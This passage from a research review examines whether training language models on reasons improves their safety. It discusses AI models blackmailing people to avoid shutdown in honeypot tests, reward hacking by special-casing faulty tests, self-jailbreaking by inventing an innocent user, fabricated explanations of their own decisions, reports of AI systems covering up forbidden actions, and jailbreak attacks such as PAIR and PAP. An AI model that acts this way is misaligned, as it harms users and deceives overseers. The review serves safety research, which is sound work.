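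The two honeypot datasets also differ in how much a model could learn from them. The first contains responses that the model was already likely to give. If the model misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests, the filter kept 78% of its responses. The average gap between the filtered responses and the model's usual ones is then −log 0.78, or about 0.25 nats for an entire transcript. All of that gap concerns the misbehavior, so a model that learned it perfectly would stop misbehaving in those scenarios, but it is hard to detect among the random variation in thousands of words. In the second dataset, the added instruction shifts the wording throughout. If it shifted each of 1,000 tokens by an average of 0.02 nats (an invented figure), the gap would be 20 nats, or 80 times as large.

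On this account, the second dataset worked better partly because it was less familiar to the model, regardless of the reasons it contained. The difficult-advice ablation is some evidence against this. Before the final rewriting, those answers also came from a prompt with material that the researchers later removed, so they differed from the model's usual answers. Yet training on them left misconduct at 19%, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough.

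The rewriting step is therefore the best clue to what mattered, but its effect is hard to interpret. The unrewritten answers came from a model with part of the constitution in its prompt, so they probably contained ethical reasoning already. Rewriting could have improved that reasoning, changed the advice, removed hedging, or made the tone more like the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues credit this step with a 19-fold reduction in misconduct, but they didn't test these possibilities separately. Because the advice could change along with the reasons for it, this ablation doesn't hold the action fixed.

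Kutasov and colleagues' summary of the honeypot result makes the comparison sound better controlled than it was. In the shorter of two posts, they describe rewriting the responses to include deliberation about values and ethics, but in the fuller account they describe sampling new responses under the added instruction. Sampling again can change everything in a transcript, most of which rewriting could have left alone.

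One added instruction, called "ruthless," told the AI to "stop at nothing" to reach its goals and to consider its own long-term interests. It makes misconduct more likely, but placing it before highly aligned responses during training lowered the later rate of misconduct further.

The loss formulas suggest that this happens because the model gives a well-behaved response a lower probability under a ruthless instruction, so training pushes harder toward it. Suppose the key token, where the AI commits to behaving well, has a probability of 60% under an ordinary prompt and 20% under the ruthless one. The direct push on that token is proportional to 1 − *p*, which doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The model also practices behaving well when its prompt encourages the opposite, as it must do in a honeypot.

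The ruthless result shows that the context around a response can change how much the model learns from it, even when the reasons in the response are no better. A drop in misconduct is therefore not a direct measure of how good the reasons were. The result doesn't refute the claim that reasons matter, since the well-behaved responses presumably still contained reasons.

Some evidence suggests that the content of the reasons matters. Sonnet 4 wrote the difficult-advice data itself, so a more capable teacher can't explain the data's success. The trained model's behavior in the blackmail test also looks like more than a learned reflex. In one published transcript, it considers five options, including blackmail, telling the company's leaders about the affair, and complaining about the rushed schedule. It rejects telling them about the affair because the affair has nothing to do with the technical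 decision. It accepts being wiped because the company's leaders approved it through a legitimate process, and it argues that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown should be shut down. The advice data had only covered other people's dilemmas. A model without this training also noticed in the same test that blackmail was ethically doubtful, but decided that its goal mattered more.

That transcript can't show which part of the change was essential, because the model reasoned before it acted. Training may have given the model a lasting aversion to blackmail, or it may have taught the model to stop and list its options, which led to a better choice.

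A cleaner experiment would start with finished transcripts and change only the reasoning, keeping every tool call and final decision the same. One version would explain the decision by its effect on other people, another by the risk of getting caught, and a third by practical details of the job. The researchers could then match the versions for length and for the probability the original model assigns them. If training on the first version still produced much better behavior in new situations, the content of the reasons would be the most likely cause.

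### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues extended the idea by training models on text about Claude's values, written as ordinary documents instead of chat transcripts. Some documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and others were fiction about well-behaved AI systems. The researchers liked fiction because a narrator can describe both what a character does and why.

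They trained base models on these documents, then on general conversations. A large collection that emphasized positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar tests. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories showed AI characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think this focus on psychological health helped, but say any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

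A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The researchers found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions and to blackmail less. This is encouraging, but models trained on more documents would probably improve on all three measures even if recall had no effect on behavior. Models also answered open-ended questions differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

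The benefits of the documents lasted through further RL on a smaller Claude model, and models that began RL with better behavior kept their lead throughout. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were useless for the requests and the users' messages stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the honeypots during RL. This change added no reasons, so variety in the training data can broaden good behavior without them.

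These results are more positive than those from OpenAI's test of similar documents, in which models trained on stories about good and bad AI scored about the same on most conversation tests. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

### Reasons drawn from rules and from cases

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, varied whether the reasoning drew on detailed rules or on examples. They borrowed the distinction from law, where statutes set out general rules and precedents show how courts applied them. In their example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts itself. A model that follows a rule against helping with cyberattacks would refuse, but one that has seen how similar cases were decided might consider whether the code could easily harm a real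 system.

For the rule-based version, the researchers wrote detailed specifications, modeled on OpenAI's, for twelve categories of harm. A model reasoned over the specification for each request, and GPT-4o removed poor results, leaving 500 examples. For the case-based version, the model received a short general principle, such as respecting social norms and the law, with a few illustrative cases, and wrote new reasoning and answers for the same harmful requests. A third version paired every request with the same refusal sentence.

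The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Deepthought-8B, an open reasoning model, and attacked them with PAIR and with PAP, which wraps a harmful request in a persuasive argument. The table shows attack success rates.

| Training | Llama, PAIR / PAP | Deepthought, PAIR / PAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 19% | 84% / 49% |
| Fixed refusals | 37% / 9% | 51% / 6% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38% / 15% | 80% / 40% |
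| Reasoning from cases | 30% / 12% | 79% / 31% |

Reasoning from cases beat reasoning from rules in all four comparisons, though by only about one point for Deepthought under PAIR. It also made the models more likely to answer harmless questions. Jin and colleagues suggest that long lists of rules lead a model to match requests against the list, so it overreacts to harmless wording and misses harms that aren't listed.

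But fixed refusals protected Deepthought far better than either kind of reasoning, and they also did best against PAP on Llama. They caused the usual large drop in helpfulness on harmless questions, so the low attack success rates are not evidence that the models understood the attacks better. The results do show that training on reasons isn't automatically the strongest defense.

The comparison between rules and cases also has flaws. The case-based prompt used examples, but it also differed in length and detail, so the advantage might have come from dropping the long specification. The answers weren't the same either. The case-based data still included some refusals without reasoning and some flawed reasoning that ended in a harmful answer. The refusals could have added some protection, while the harmful answers should have reduced it.

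Jin and colleagues also tested putting the rules or cases in the prompt without any training. Cases again led to fewer successful attacks than rules, but both made Llama 3 8B much easier to attack. PAIR succeeded against it 44% of the time with no safety prompt, 78% with rules and 72% with cases. For Deepthought, both prompts lowered PAIR's success rate, from 84% to 56% with rules and 48% with cases. A prompt to reason about safety may help only a model that already reasons well.

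Their final method, CADA, used RL on the model's own case-based reasoning. A harmful answer scored −1, a refusal without reasoning scored 0, and a refusal with any reasoning scored 1. The reward depended only on whether reasoning was present, so a refusal with an irrelevant argument would also have scored 1. The researchers chose this rule after finding that the models' reasons for correct refusals were generally sensible.

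CADA lowered PAIR's success against Llama to 20% and PAP's to 8%, lower than any of the SFT versions did. Llama also answered 89% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 88% before training and 85% after SFT on case-based reasoning. It kept answering them although every training request called for a refusal, perhaps because CADA also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behavior. These results show that RL can improve both safety and helpfulness without grading the quality of reasons. But the reasons that earned the reward were mostly good, so their quality may still have mattered.

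### How far the effects reach

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and they don't regard them as a replacement for good RL. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so other companies may get different results with their own models and training methods. They also can't fully explain why their methods work, including why documents taught the constitution better than conversations did.

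Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never resort to blackmail in the blackmail test, but these perfect scores also need careful interpretation. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on similar honeypots, so its score is weak evidence of generalization. Later models didn't get that training, though those pretrained after Anthropic published the test may have had descriptions of it in their training data. The researchers say that a score of 0% on their current tests doesn't rule out harmful autonomous action elsewhere.

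Lindsey (2026) is more worried in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which comes from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Writing seven months after the honeypot results, Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey argues that developers increasingly need to look inside models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. What models write may also become a less reliable guide to their thinking, since the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

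This post discusses research priorities and doesn't test the effect of reasons, so it doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues' results. But the incidents are a reason to interpret those results narrowly. Training on the advice data clearly generalized further than training on the honeypot data, but the resulting character could still be far from consistent across all situations. Two of the earlier findings suggest such a limit. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, and later models still gave different answers about Claude's beliefs and their own. A model can learn good reasons but associate them mainly with a character called Claude, and its behavior will then depend on whether it takes itself to be playing that character.

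## Correct outcomes with reasoning that teaches something else

Kutasov and colleagues improved the reasoning behind good behavior. The opposite experiment makes the reasoning worse while keeping the behavior good. If the content of reasons shapes what a model learns, training on honest actions with dubious reasoning should make the model less honest. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found this effect in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a small coding experiment and the one Turner has cited in support of his view of reward.

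### Honest code with reasoning about tests

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems and the test cases used to check its solutions. One test case in each problem was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The model could pass every test only by writing code that checked for the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected. The researchers counted this as cheating.

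To make the training data, the researchers added a system prompt telling GPT-4o-mini that it had to pass the tests to be rewarded, even if that meant cheating. With this prompt, it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, discarded those that cheated, and kept one of the rest at random, which left only 146 examples. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining chains of thought and code. This is context distillation of a bad instruction, except that the filter had removed every example in which the model cheated.

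On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers instead kept the system prompt during training, the model cheated less often than the original, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The reasoning is the likely cause. Half of the chains of thought mention a test case, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. In one example, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model notices the mistake, considers adding a condition to get around it, and then writes correct code. In another, it decides to go along with the faulty tests but still writes a genuine solution. Most examples are less suspicious than these. The researchers read ten at random and judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

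This may have outweighed the honesty of all 146 solutions because GPT-4o-mini already wrote honest code most of the time but, without the system prompt, rarely wrote about satisfying the tests. The loss would then have been higher on the reasoning than on the code, so training would have changed the reasoning more.

Some invented numbers show how this could increase cheating. Suppose a model thinks about satisfying the faulty test in 10% of its attempts, cheats in half of those, and never cheats otherwise, so it cheats in 5% of attempts overall. Training on the honest examples might make it think about satisfying the test in 40% of attempts but, because all the examples end honestly, cheat in only 30% of those. Its overall cheating rate would then rise to 12%. The rate would fall for a model that starts out thinking about satisfying the test in 90% of attempts and cheating in 80% of those.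 Training could hardly make that model think about it more often, so the main effect would be to make it cheat less often when it does.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained several other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, again without the system prompt, and the results fit this pattern. GPT-4o cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more when trained without the system prompt than when trained with it. So in these experiments, the reasoning about tests consistently made training on honest solutions less effective, even when the training reduced cheating.

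### Objections to the experiment

The filter could have missed some cheating, since a language model did most of the judging. But there were so few examples that the researchers could read many of them, and they removed two or three cheating solutions the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needs no judge because the model picks either an honest program or a cheating one.

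Filtering may also have changed the mix of problems. If it removed those where cheating was most tempting, the remaining problems might be ones where a model inclined to cheat could only talk about cheating. Sampling ten solutions per problem makes this less likely. Even if the model cheats on a problem 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten solutions is honest, so most such problems would have stayed in the data.

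The small scale is a more serious limitation. Azarbal and colleagues found the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice version, and the test problems closely resembled the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show that the tendency to cheat would spread to other kinds of work. They also say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

Subliminal learning is the hardest objection to dismiss. GPT-4o-mini was both teacher and student, the most favorable condition for subliminal learning, and the code alone could have carried the tendency. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference for cats can pass to a student through code as well as number sequences, even after filtering removes the word "cat" and subtler references. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), earlier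 researchers also found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which belong to the same family as the models Azarbal and colleagues used.

A tendency to cheat can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of a Qwen model so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it couldn't otherwise win. They had the altered model write number sequences, then trained an unaltered copy on them. The copy tried to cheat in 58% of its games, compared with 11% before training. Copies trained on numbers from an unaltered model cheated no more than 7% of the time.

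However, that experiment used 100,000 number sequences and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. This gives a student far more to learn from than 146 ordinary examples. The results on other models are also evidence against a purely subliminal effect, which should mostly disappear when teacher and student come from different base models. The results were strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have contributed there. All the students came from OpenAI, so a test on another developer's model would be more convincing.

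The experiment also lacks an obvious control, training on the code alone with the chains of thought deleted. If cheating still rose, the code itself must have carried the tendency; otherwise, the reasoning must have been responsible. Another useful control would keep the chains of thought but leave out the roughly 47 examples that state an intention to pass the tests.

### The control on a different task

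Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *Conditional misalignment*, using a task in which the answers were bad and the reasoning was innocent. They had Qwen3-32B deliberately answer trivia questions wrong, under a prompt that presented this as a game. They then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on about 6,000 of these answers, with or without the chains of thought. Training on bad answers can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, so they asked the trained models open-ended questions with chain of thought turned off.

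With the game prompt restored, the model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time after training on answers alone and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning contained innocent explanations for the wrong answers, such as that the user wanted them. Since the model couldn't reason before answering in either case, the difference must have come from training.

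In both experiments, the model's behavior seems to have shifted in the direction of the reasoning. Honest code with reasoning about tests led to more cheating, and false answers with an innocent explanation led to less misbehavior. The second result is modest. It comes from three training runs per condition, and the effect was weaker when Qwen3-32B was the student. Training on answers that a model had written without thinking led to 18.4% misaligned answers. The answers-only version kept the empty markers where the reasoning had been, so some of its large improvement over that dataset may come from the format. With prompts that differed from the training prompt, misbehavior was close to its original level either way.

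The same paper by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describes later work in which Azarbal and colleagues reverse their method. They generate responses under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then train on them as if the prompts had allowed it. This method, which they call recontextualization, teaches a model to resist misbehavior even when its instructions permit it, much as Kutasov and colleagues' "ruthless" prompt did. Swapping the prompt can therefore help or harm, depending on which prompt produced the text. But the swap affects what a model learns from the whole response, so success with this method doesn't show how much the reasoning contributes.

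The problem could matter for ordinary development, because companies often train new models on chains of thought from older ones. Developers select these chains mainly for reaching correct answers, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the older model's goals and values can still pass through them, even when developers filter against some of those goals and values. The perfect-labels experiment supports this, at least for a narrow goal and a filter that checks only the final code.

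### Mathematics with and without the reasoning

Training on chains of thought can weaken a model's safety even when they contain nothing about cheating or harm. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B solve about 20,000 mathematics problems and kept only the correct responses, each of which had a long chain of thought followed by a step-by-step solution. They made a second dataset by deleting the chains of thought from these responses. They then trained base models on each dataset and gave them 300 harmful requests.

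They also looked for "self-rationalization," in which a model talks itself into answering, for example by deciding that the information is for educational purposes. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| Training | Responses with self-rationalization | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics, written solutions only | 31.0% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics, chains of thought and written solutions | 67.3% | 53.7% |

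Two other base models, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B, also became much less safe with the chains of thought than without them. The mathematics was the same in both cases, so its subject matter can't explain the gap.

The model trained on chains of thought also doesn't seem to have simply become better at answering all requests, including harmful ones. The 14-billion-parameter model trained without chains of thought was much safer, yet it scored higher on a test of open-ended answers, at 2.11 compared with 1.42. But in Ren and colleagues' comparison, the longer training text or the extra thinking at run time could still explain the difference in safety.

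The self-rationalization figures are less reliable than the attack success rates. The detector counts phrases in the model's thinking, such as educational framing, legal warnings and changes of direction, and flags a response with more than two. A longer chain of thought has more room for such phrases, and a legal warning can just as well lead to a refusal. Training on written solutions alone raised self-rationalization by 25 percentage points but attack success by only 3, so these phrases don't reliably lead to harmful answers. During training with chains of thought, both measures rose, with a correlation of 0.98. Ren and colleagues say this association doesn't establish an internal cause, and two things that both increase during training will often correlate.

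*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports similar damage after fine-tuning on mathematical, logical and commonsense reasoning. One exception was a small model, OLMo2-1B, which became about 4 to 5 points safer on the same set of harmful requests after training on logic or commonsense questions.

The chains of thought also helped outside mathematics, raising Qwen3-14B's coding score from 38% to 55%, while the written solutions alone raised it to only 40%. Even chains of thought about Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, raised the coding score to 44% and the score on a mathematics competition from 15% to 42%. The written mathematics solutions raised the competition score to only 17%. Countdown teaches hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model seems to have learned general procedures such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends.

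This transfer depended on the model and on how long training lasted. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, learned to write long responses but improved little or got worse. Larger models often got worse outside mathematics before they improved, so a researcher who stopped early could have concluded that the reasoning didn't generalize. The same could happen in a short experiment on safety rationales.

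### Inventing an innocent user

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) examines how such models justify helping with harmful requests. The term refers to a model reasoning its way around its own safety training when the user hasn't tried to trick it. For instance, when asked for help stealing shoppers' card details, one model notes that this is a serious crime, then supposes that the user might be a security professional testing a store's defenses, and helps. Other models decide that the request is hypothetical, or think of some good that could come from answering.

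Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models whose developers had trained them on harmless material such as mathematics, code and puzzles. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in StrongREJECT before that training and to between 60% and 95% afterward. The rates rose whether the training used SFT, RL or both. These figures aren't directly comparable with Ren and colleagues' because Yong and Bach used a much lower threshold for counting an answer as harmful.

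The models could still recognize harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models directly whether the requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them correctly. Unlike Wang and colleagues' refusal-trained models, which seemed to leave their safety knowledge unused, these models included it in their reasoning and then justified complying anyway.

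Self-jailbreaking appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so many harmful answers came without an invented excuse. Yong and Bach's explanation is that harmless reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general, and the excuses then make a particular request seem less harmful. The tests of nine models didn't include a version trained on answers alone. Ren and colleagues' experiment has that control, though its base models hadn't gone through separate safety training.

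The damage was also fairly easy to repair. Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data of one 7-billion-parameter model. The model then refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability.

### A habit of arguing

These experiments suggest that chains of thought can pass on both particular reasons and a general habit of arguing. A particular reason, such as "I need to pass these tests," favors some actions over others. It makes cheating more likely when a test is faulty but is irrelevant to a request for a stolen password. A habit of arguing can produce reasons for almost any conclusion. Ren and colleagues suggest that long mathematical reasoning teaches a model to explore alternatives and persist through obstacles. The model's own tendency to refuse is the obstacle when a request is harmful.

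Developers would need different methods to detect the two problems. A person reading Azarbal and colleagues' data could find the statements about passing tests and remove them. Reading the training data would have helped much less with s1.1, one of the models Yong and Bach studied. Its developers trained it on only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of its common excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical," in them. The model produced the excuses when given requests that those examples didn't cover.

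Because Ren and colleagues kept only correct solutions, every chain of thought in their mathematics data ends with an answer rather than a decision not to give one. A model could learn from this that thinking should lead to an answer, whatever the question. Safety data can have the opposite bias, as it did for the STAR-1 models trained only on harmful requests.

This explanation is a guess, but an experiment could test it without using any safety data. Researchers could add mathematics problems to the training data that are unsolvable or leave out a necessary fact, with chains of thought that correctly conclude that no answer is possible. If attack success then rose much less than with the original data, the habit of always reaching an answer would probably be a large part of the problem. If it rose just as much, long reasoning itself would be the more likely cause, and developers would need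 examples of reasoning about harm to offset its effect.

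## Whether the stated reason drives the decision at run time

The reasoning a model writes before a decision may not be what causes it. A model that invents an innocent user and then answers a harmful request might have answered anyway. Similarly, a model that gives a good reason before refusing might have refused without it. If the reason has no effect on the decision, a developer who reads the chain of thought to find out why the model refused could be misled.

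Researchers can edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. They can also cut it short and have the model finish from there, which shows when the outcome stops varying. A third method is to train a probe, a simple classifier run on the model's internal activity, to predict the decision before the model writes any reasoning. A successful probe shows that the outcome was predictable at that point, but not that it was already fixed.

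### Inserting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open reasoning models 50 questions that each called for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had an expected item, in this case Albert Einstein, and the models included the expected item in over 99% of lists. The researchers then inserted a thought into the chain of thought, written as the model's own, in which the model decided to leave that item out and gave a reason. Absurd reasons had about as much effect as credible ones. Depending on the model, the share of lists with the expected item fell by 73 to 92 percentage points with absurd reasons and by 56 to 93 points with credible ones.

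The answers clearly followed the chain of thought but may not have followed the reasons in it. Each inserted thought stated a decision as well as a reason, and the quality of the reason made little difference. Inserting the decision alone would show how much the reason adds. The lists were also easy to influence because there is no correct list of the greatest scientists, whereas a thought in favor of answering a harmful request would have to compete with safety training.

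When asked why the item was missing, the models often failed to mention the inserted thought that caused the omission. They acknowledged it between 1% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and the reason, and least often when the reason would have looked bad. Many instead made up a respectable explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. A model's later account of its decision is therefore poor evidence of what caused it, even when the cause appears in its chain of thought.

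### Different chains of thought for the same request

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested refusals directly. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, had four open models write five chains of thought for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each chain. A grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

In all four models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that scores varied less among answers that followed the same chain of thought than across all answers. This drop wouldn't appear if the prompt alone settled the outcome, because it wouldn't matter which chain the model wrote. For example, if one chain always leads to a score of 0 and another, equally common, always leads to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each chain. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the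 average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a finished chain of thought often ends by stating the verdict. In a more informative test, the researchers took prompts on which different chains led to different outcomes, cut the chains after each sentence, and had the model write ten new endings from each cut. The outcome was often settled after the first sentence in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while in GPT-OSS-20B it settled gradually over the whole chain.

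The first sentence usually restates the request and gives hardly any reason to refuse or comply. Yet for one request about identity theft, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both models may have learned from their teacher which openings go with which outcomes, a much shallower lesson than the rationales were supposed to teach.

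The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more encouraging. OpenAI trained the model with deliberative alignment, and its decision forms gradually, as one would expect if it works through a policy before answering. But OpenAI also trained it with RL, while the distilled models had only SFT and no documented safety training of their own, so we can't attribute the difference to deliberative alignment specifically.

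### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found a smaller role for the chain of thought. They tested four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using the model's internal activity at the first token of the chain of thought.

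The probes had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes' balanced accuracy, which counts refusals and compliant answers equally, was 76% to 88%. Probes given only the first word did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply at the end of the prompt, just before the model started to write.

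Ri and colleagues then cut each chain of thought at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first 20% of the chain, average disagreement was already below 0.2 in every model, and a 95-to-5 split would score roughly 0.2.

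The baseline for this result is a coin flip, which is easy to beat because many requests have an obvious answer. A better baseline would be the disagreement before any reasoning. The result also doesn't show how much the first fifth of the chain contributes, and in the distilled Llama model, the first sentence alone could determine the outcome.

They also tested for changes of mind. Three frontier models labeled each sentence in a sample of chains as leaning toward refusal, compliance, or neither. Only 15% to 34% of the chains switched between refusal and compliance, and 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the final answer. Most switches came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so reasoning of the intended kind does occur in these models but is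 rare.

Turning the chain of thought off changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of requests. With it on, GPT-OSS-20B was more likely to refuse and the other three models were more likely to comply. No model gave both fewer harmful answers and fewer false refusals with the chain of thought on.

Early prediction also works for decisions unrelated to safety. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two open models would call a tool. The probes scored above 0.9 on the same measure before the models had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to steer them toward the opposite decision. In one example, a user asks for a song, but the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play music. With its internal activity altered, it writes reasoning that leads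 it to set the volume to 100.

This is a fairly pure case of post-hoc rationalization, since the researchers know what caused the decision and it never appears in the chain of thought. But reasoning in favor of the imposed choice still seems to make the model more likely to choose it. At the strongest setting, the push changed the decisions of one model, Qwen3-4B, 26% to 62% of the time when it could think first and 18% to 29% of the time when it couldn't.

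*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026) warns against treating a successful probe as evidence of a decision, because a model's internal activity must contain what it needs to produce a candidate answer's name just before the name appears. A probe could pick this up even if the model is only considering that answer. The objection is strongest for probes placed just before such a mention and weaker at the start of the chain of thought, when the model is still far from writing its answer.

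### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, describe models that seem about to refuse and then comply. They used a probe to assign a refusal score to each point in the chain of thought. In models that did badly on safety tests, the score for harmful requests rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models that did well on those tests had little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and led to more refusals.

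Yin and colleagues take the high scores to mean that the model intends to refuse until the last moment, when a few of its internal components suppress the refusal. But the scores could mean only that the model has recognized the request as harmful, because in the probe's training data the harmful requests were always refused and the ordinary ones always answered. This would fit Yong and Bach's finding that self-jailbreaking models usually identified a request as harmful in their reasoning and then helped anyway. Ri and colleagues trained their probes on what each model went on to do, which is why an early signal predicted the outcome in their experiment, unlike a high score here.

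### How early prediction and influence fit together

The results of Ri and colleagues and of Yamaguchi and colleagues can both be right, although they appear to conflict. Suppose a model treats 76% of requests the same way every time, while its decision on the other 24% depends on which chain of thought it writes. A probe that detects only the type of request would predict the decision correctly for all of the first group and half of the second, for an accuracy of 88%. This matches the best result that Ri and colleagues report, even though the chain of thought determines every decision in the second group. Yamaguchi and colleagues cut up chains of thought only for prompts where the decision could go either way.

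These invented proportions give roughly an upper limit, because a real probe will also get some clear cases wrong. Still, they show that a probe can be highly accurate before the reasoning starts even if the reasoning plays a large role in hard cases. The hard cases matter most to a developer, since almost any safety training can handle a blunt request for a bomb recipe.

The chain of thought and the internal activity also seem to reinforce each other. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that a distilled Llama model normally refuses. Weakening the model's internal refusal signal reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the original chain of thought was kept, but nearly all when the model could write a new one. Using the new chain of thought without the internal change reversed about half.

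In that experiment the original reasoning preserved the refusal, while in Yin and colleagues' work cutting the reasoning short made models safer. The results probably differ because Yang, Meier and colleagues started with requests the model refused, so its reasoning supported refusing, whereas Yin and colleagues studied models that often ended up complying. A chain of thought seems to strengthen whichever decision it supports. These results do not show that particular reasons have that effect, and Yang, Meier and colleagues did not test whether removing the ethical sentences would change the outcome.

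### Whether safety training makes the reasoning matter more

Ri and colleagues repeated some of their tests on models whose safety training included reasons, including STAR-1, which uses DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and THINKSAFE, which uses the model's own. The test requests were harder than the usual ones, which most of these models already handle well.

| Model and training | Attack success rate | False refusals |
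|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no added training | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, THINKSAFE | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added training | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, THINKSAFE | 18.8% | 52.3% |

In each row, training improved one measure and worsened the other. Lee and colleagues reported very few false refusals after THINKSAFE training, but on a different model and an easier test. STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B far less safe, perhaps because a thousand examples in another model's style disrupted the habits it had learned through deliberative alignment.

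Training on reasons didn't make the reasoning more influential. After training on their own reasoning, models switched sides less often, and the outcome was about as predictable at the first token as before. Training on another model's reasoning made the outcome less predictable at that point, but the number of switches that affected the answer hardly changed. So a model can become safer from training on reasons without relying on them more when it decides.

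However, switches are an imperfect measure of influence, since a model that immediately finds the right reason and refuses because of it would never switch sides. Ri and colleagues also studied only open models of moderate size, which may not behave like the largest ones.

### Reasoning toward a trained conclusion

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer without reliably showing why the model chose it. Howe and Carroll (2025) demonstrated this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They used RL to give a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a preference, then asked it to follow principles that conflicted with that preference.

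The researchers trained five versions of the model. One learned to comply with harmful requests, one to prefer a safe option with a middling result, one to prefer a gamble that might turn out better or worse, one to prefer an immediate reward, and one to prefer a larger reward later. In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, each with reasoning before the answer, and the researchers used the best and worst responses as examples of what to do and what to avoid. They rewarded the trained behavior and correct formatting, but did not directly reward or penalize the content of the reasoning. Most versions reached the maximum training reward within ten rounds.

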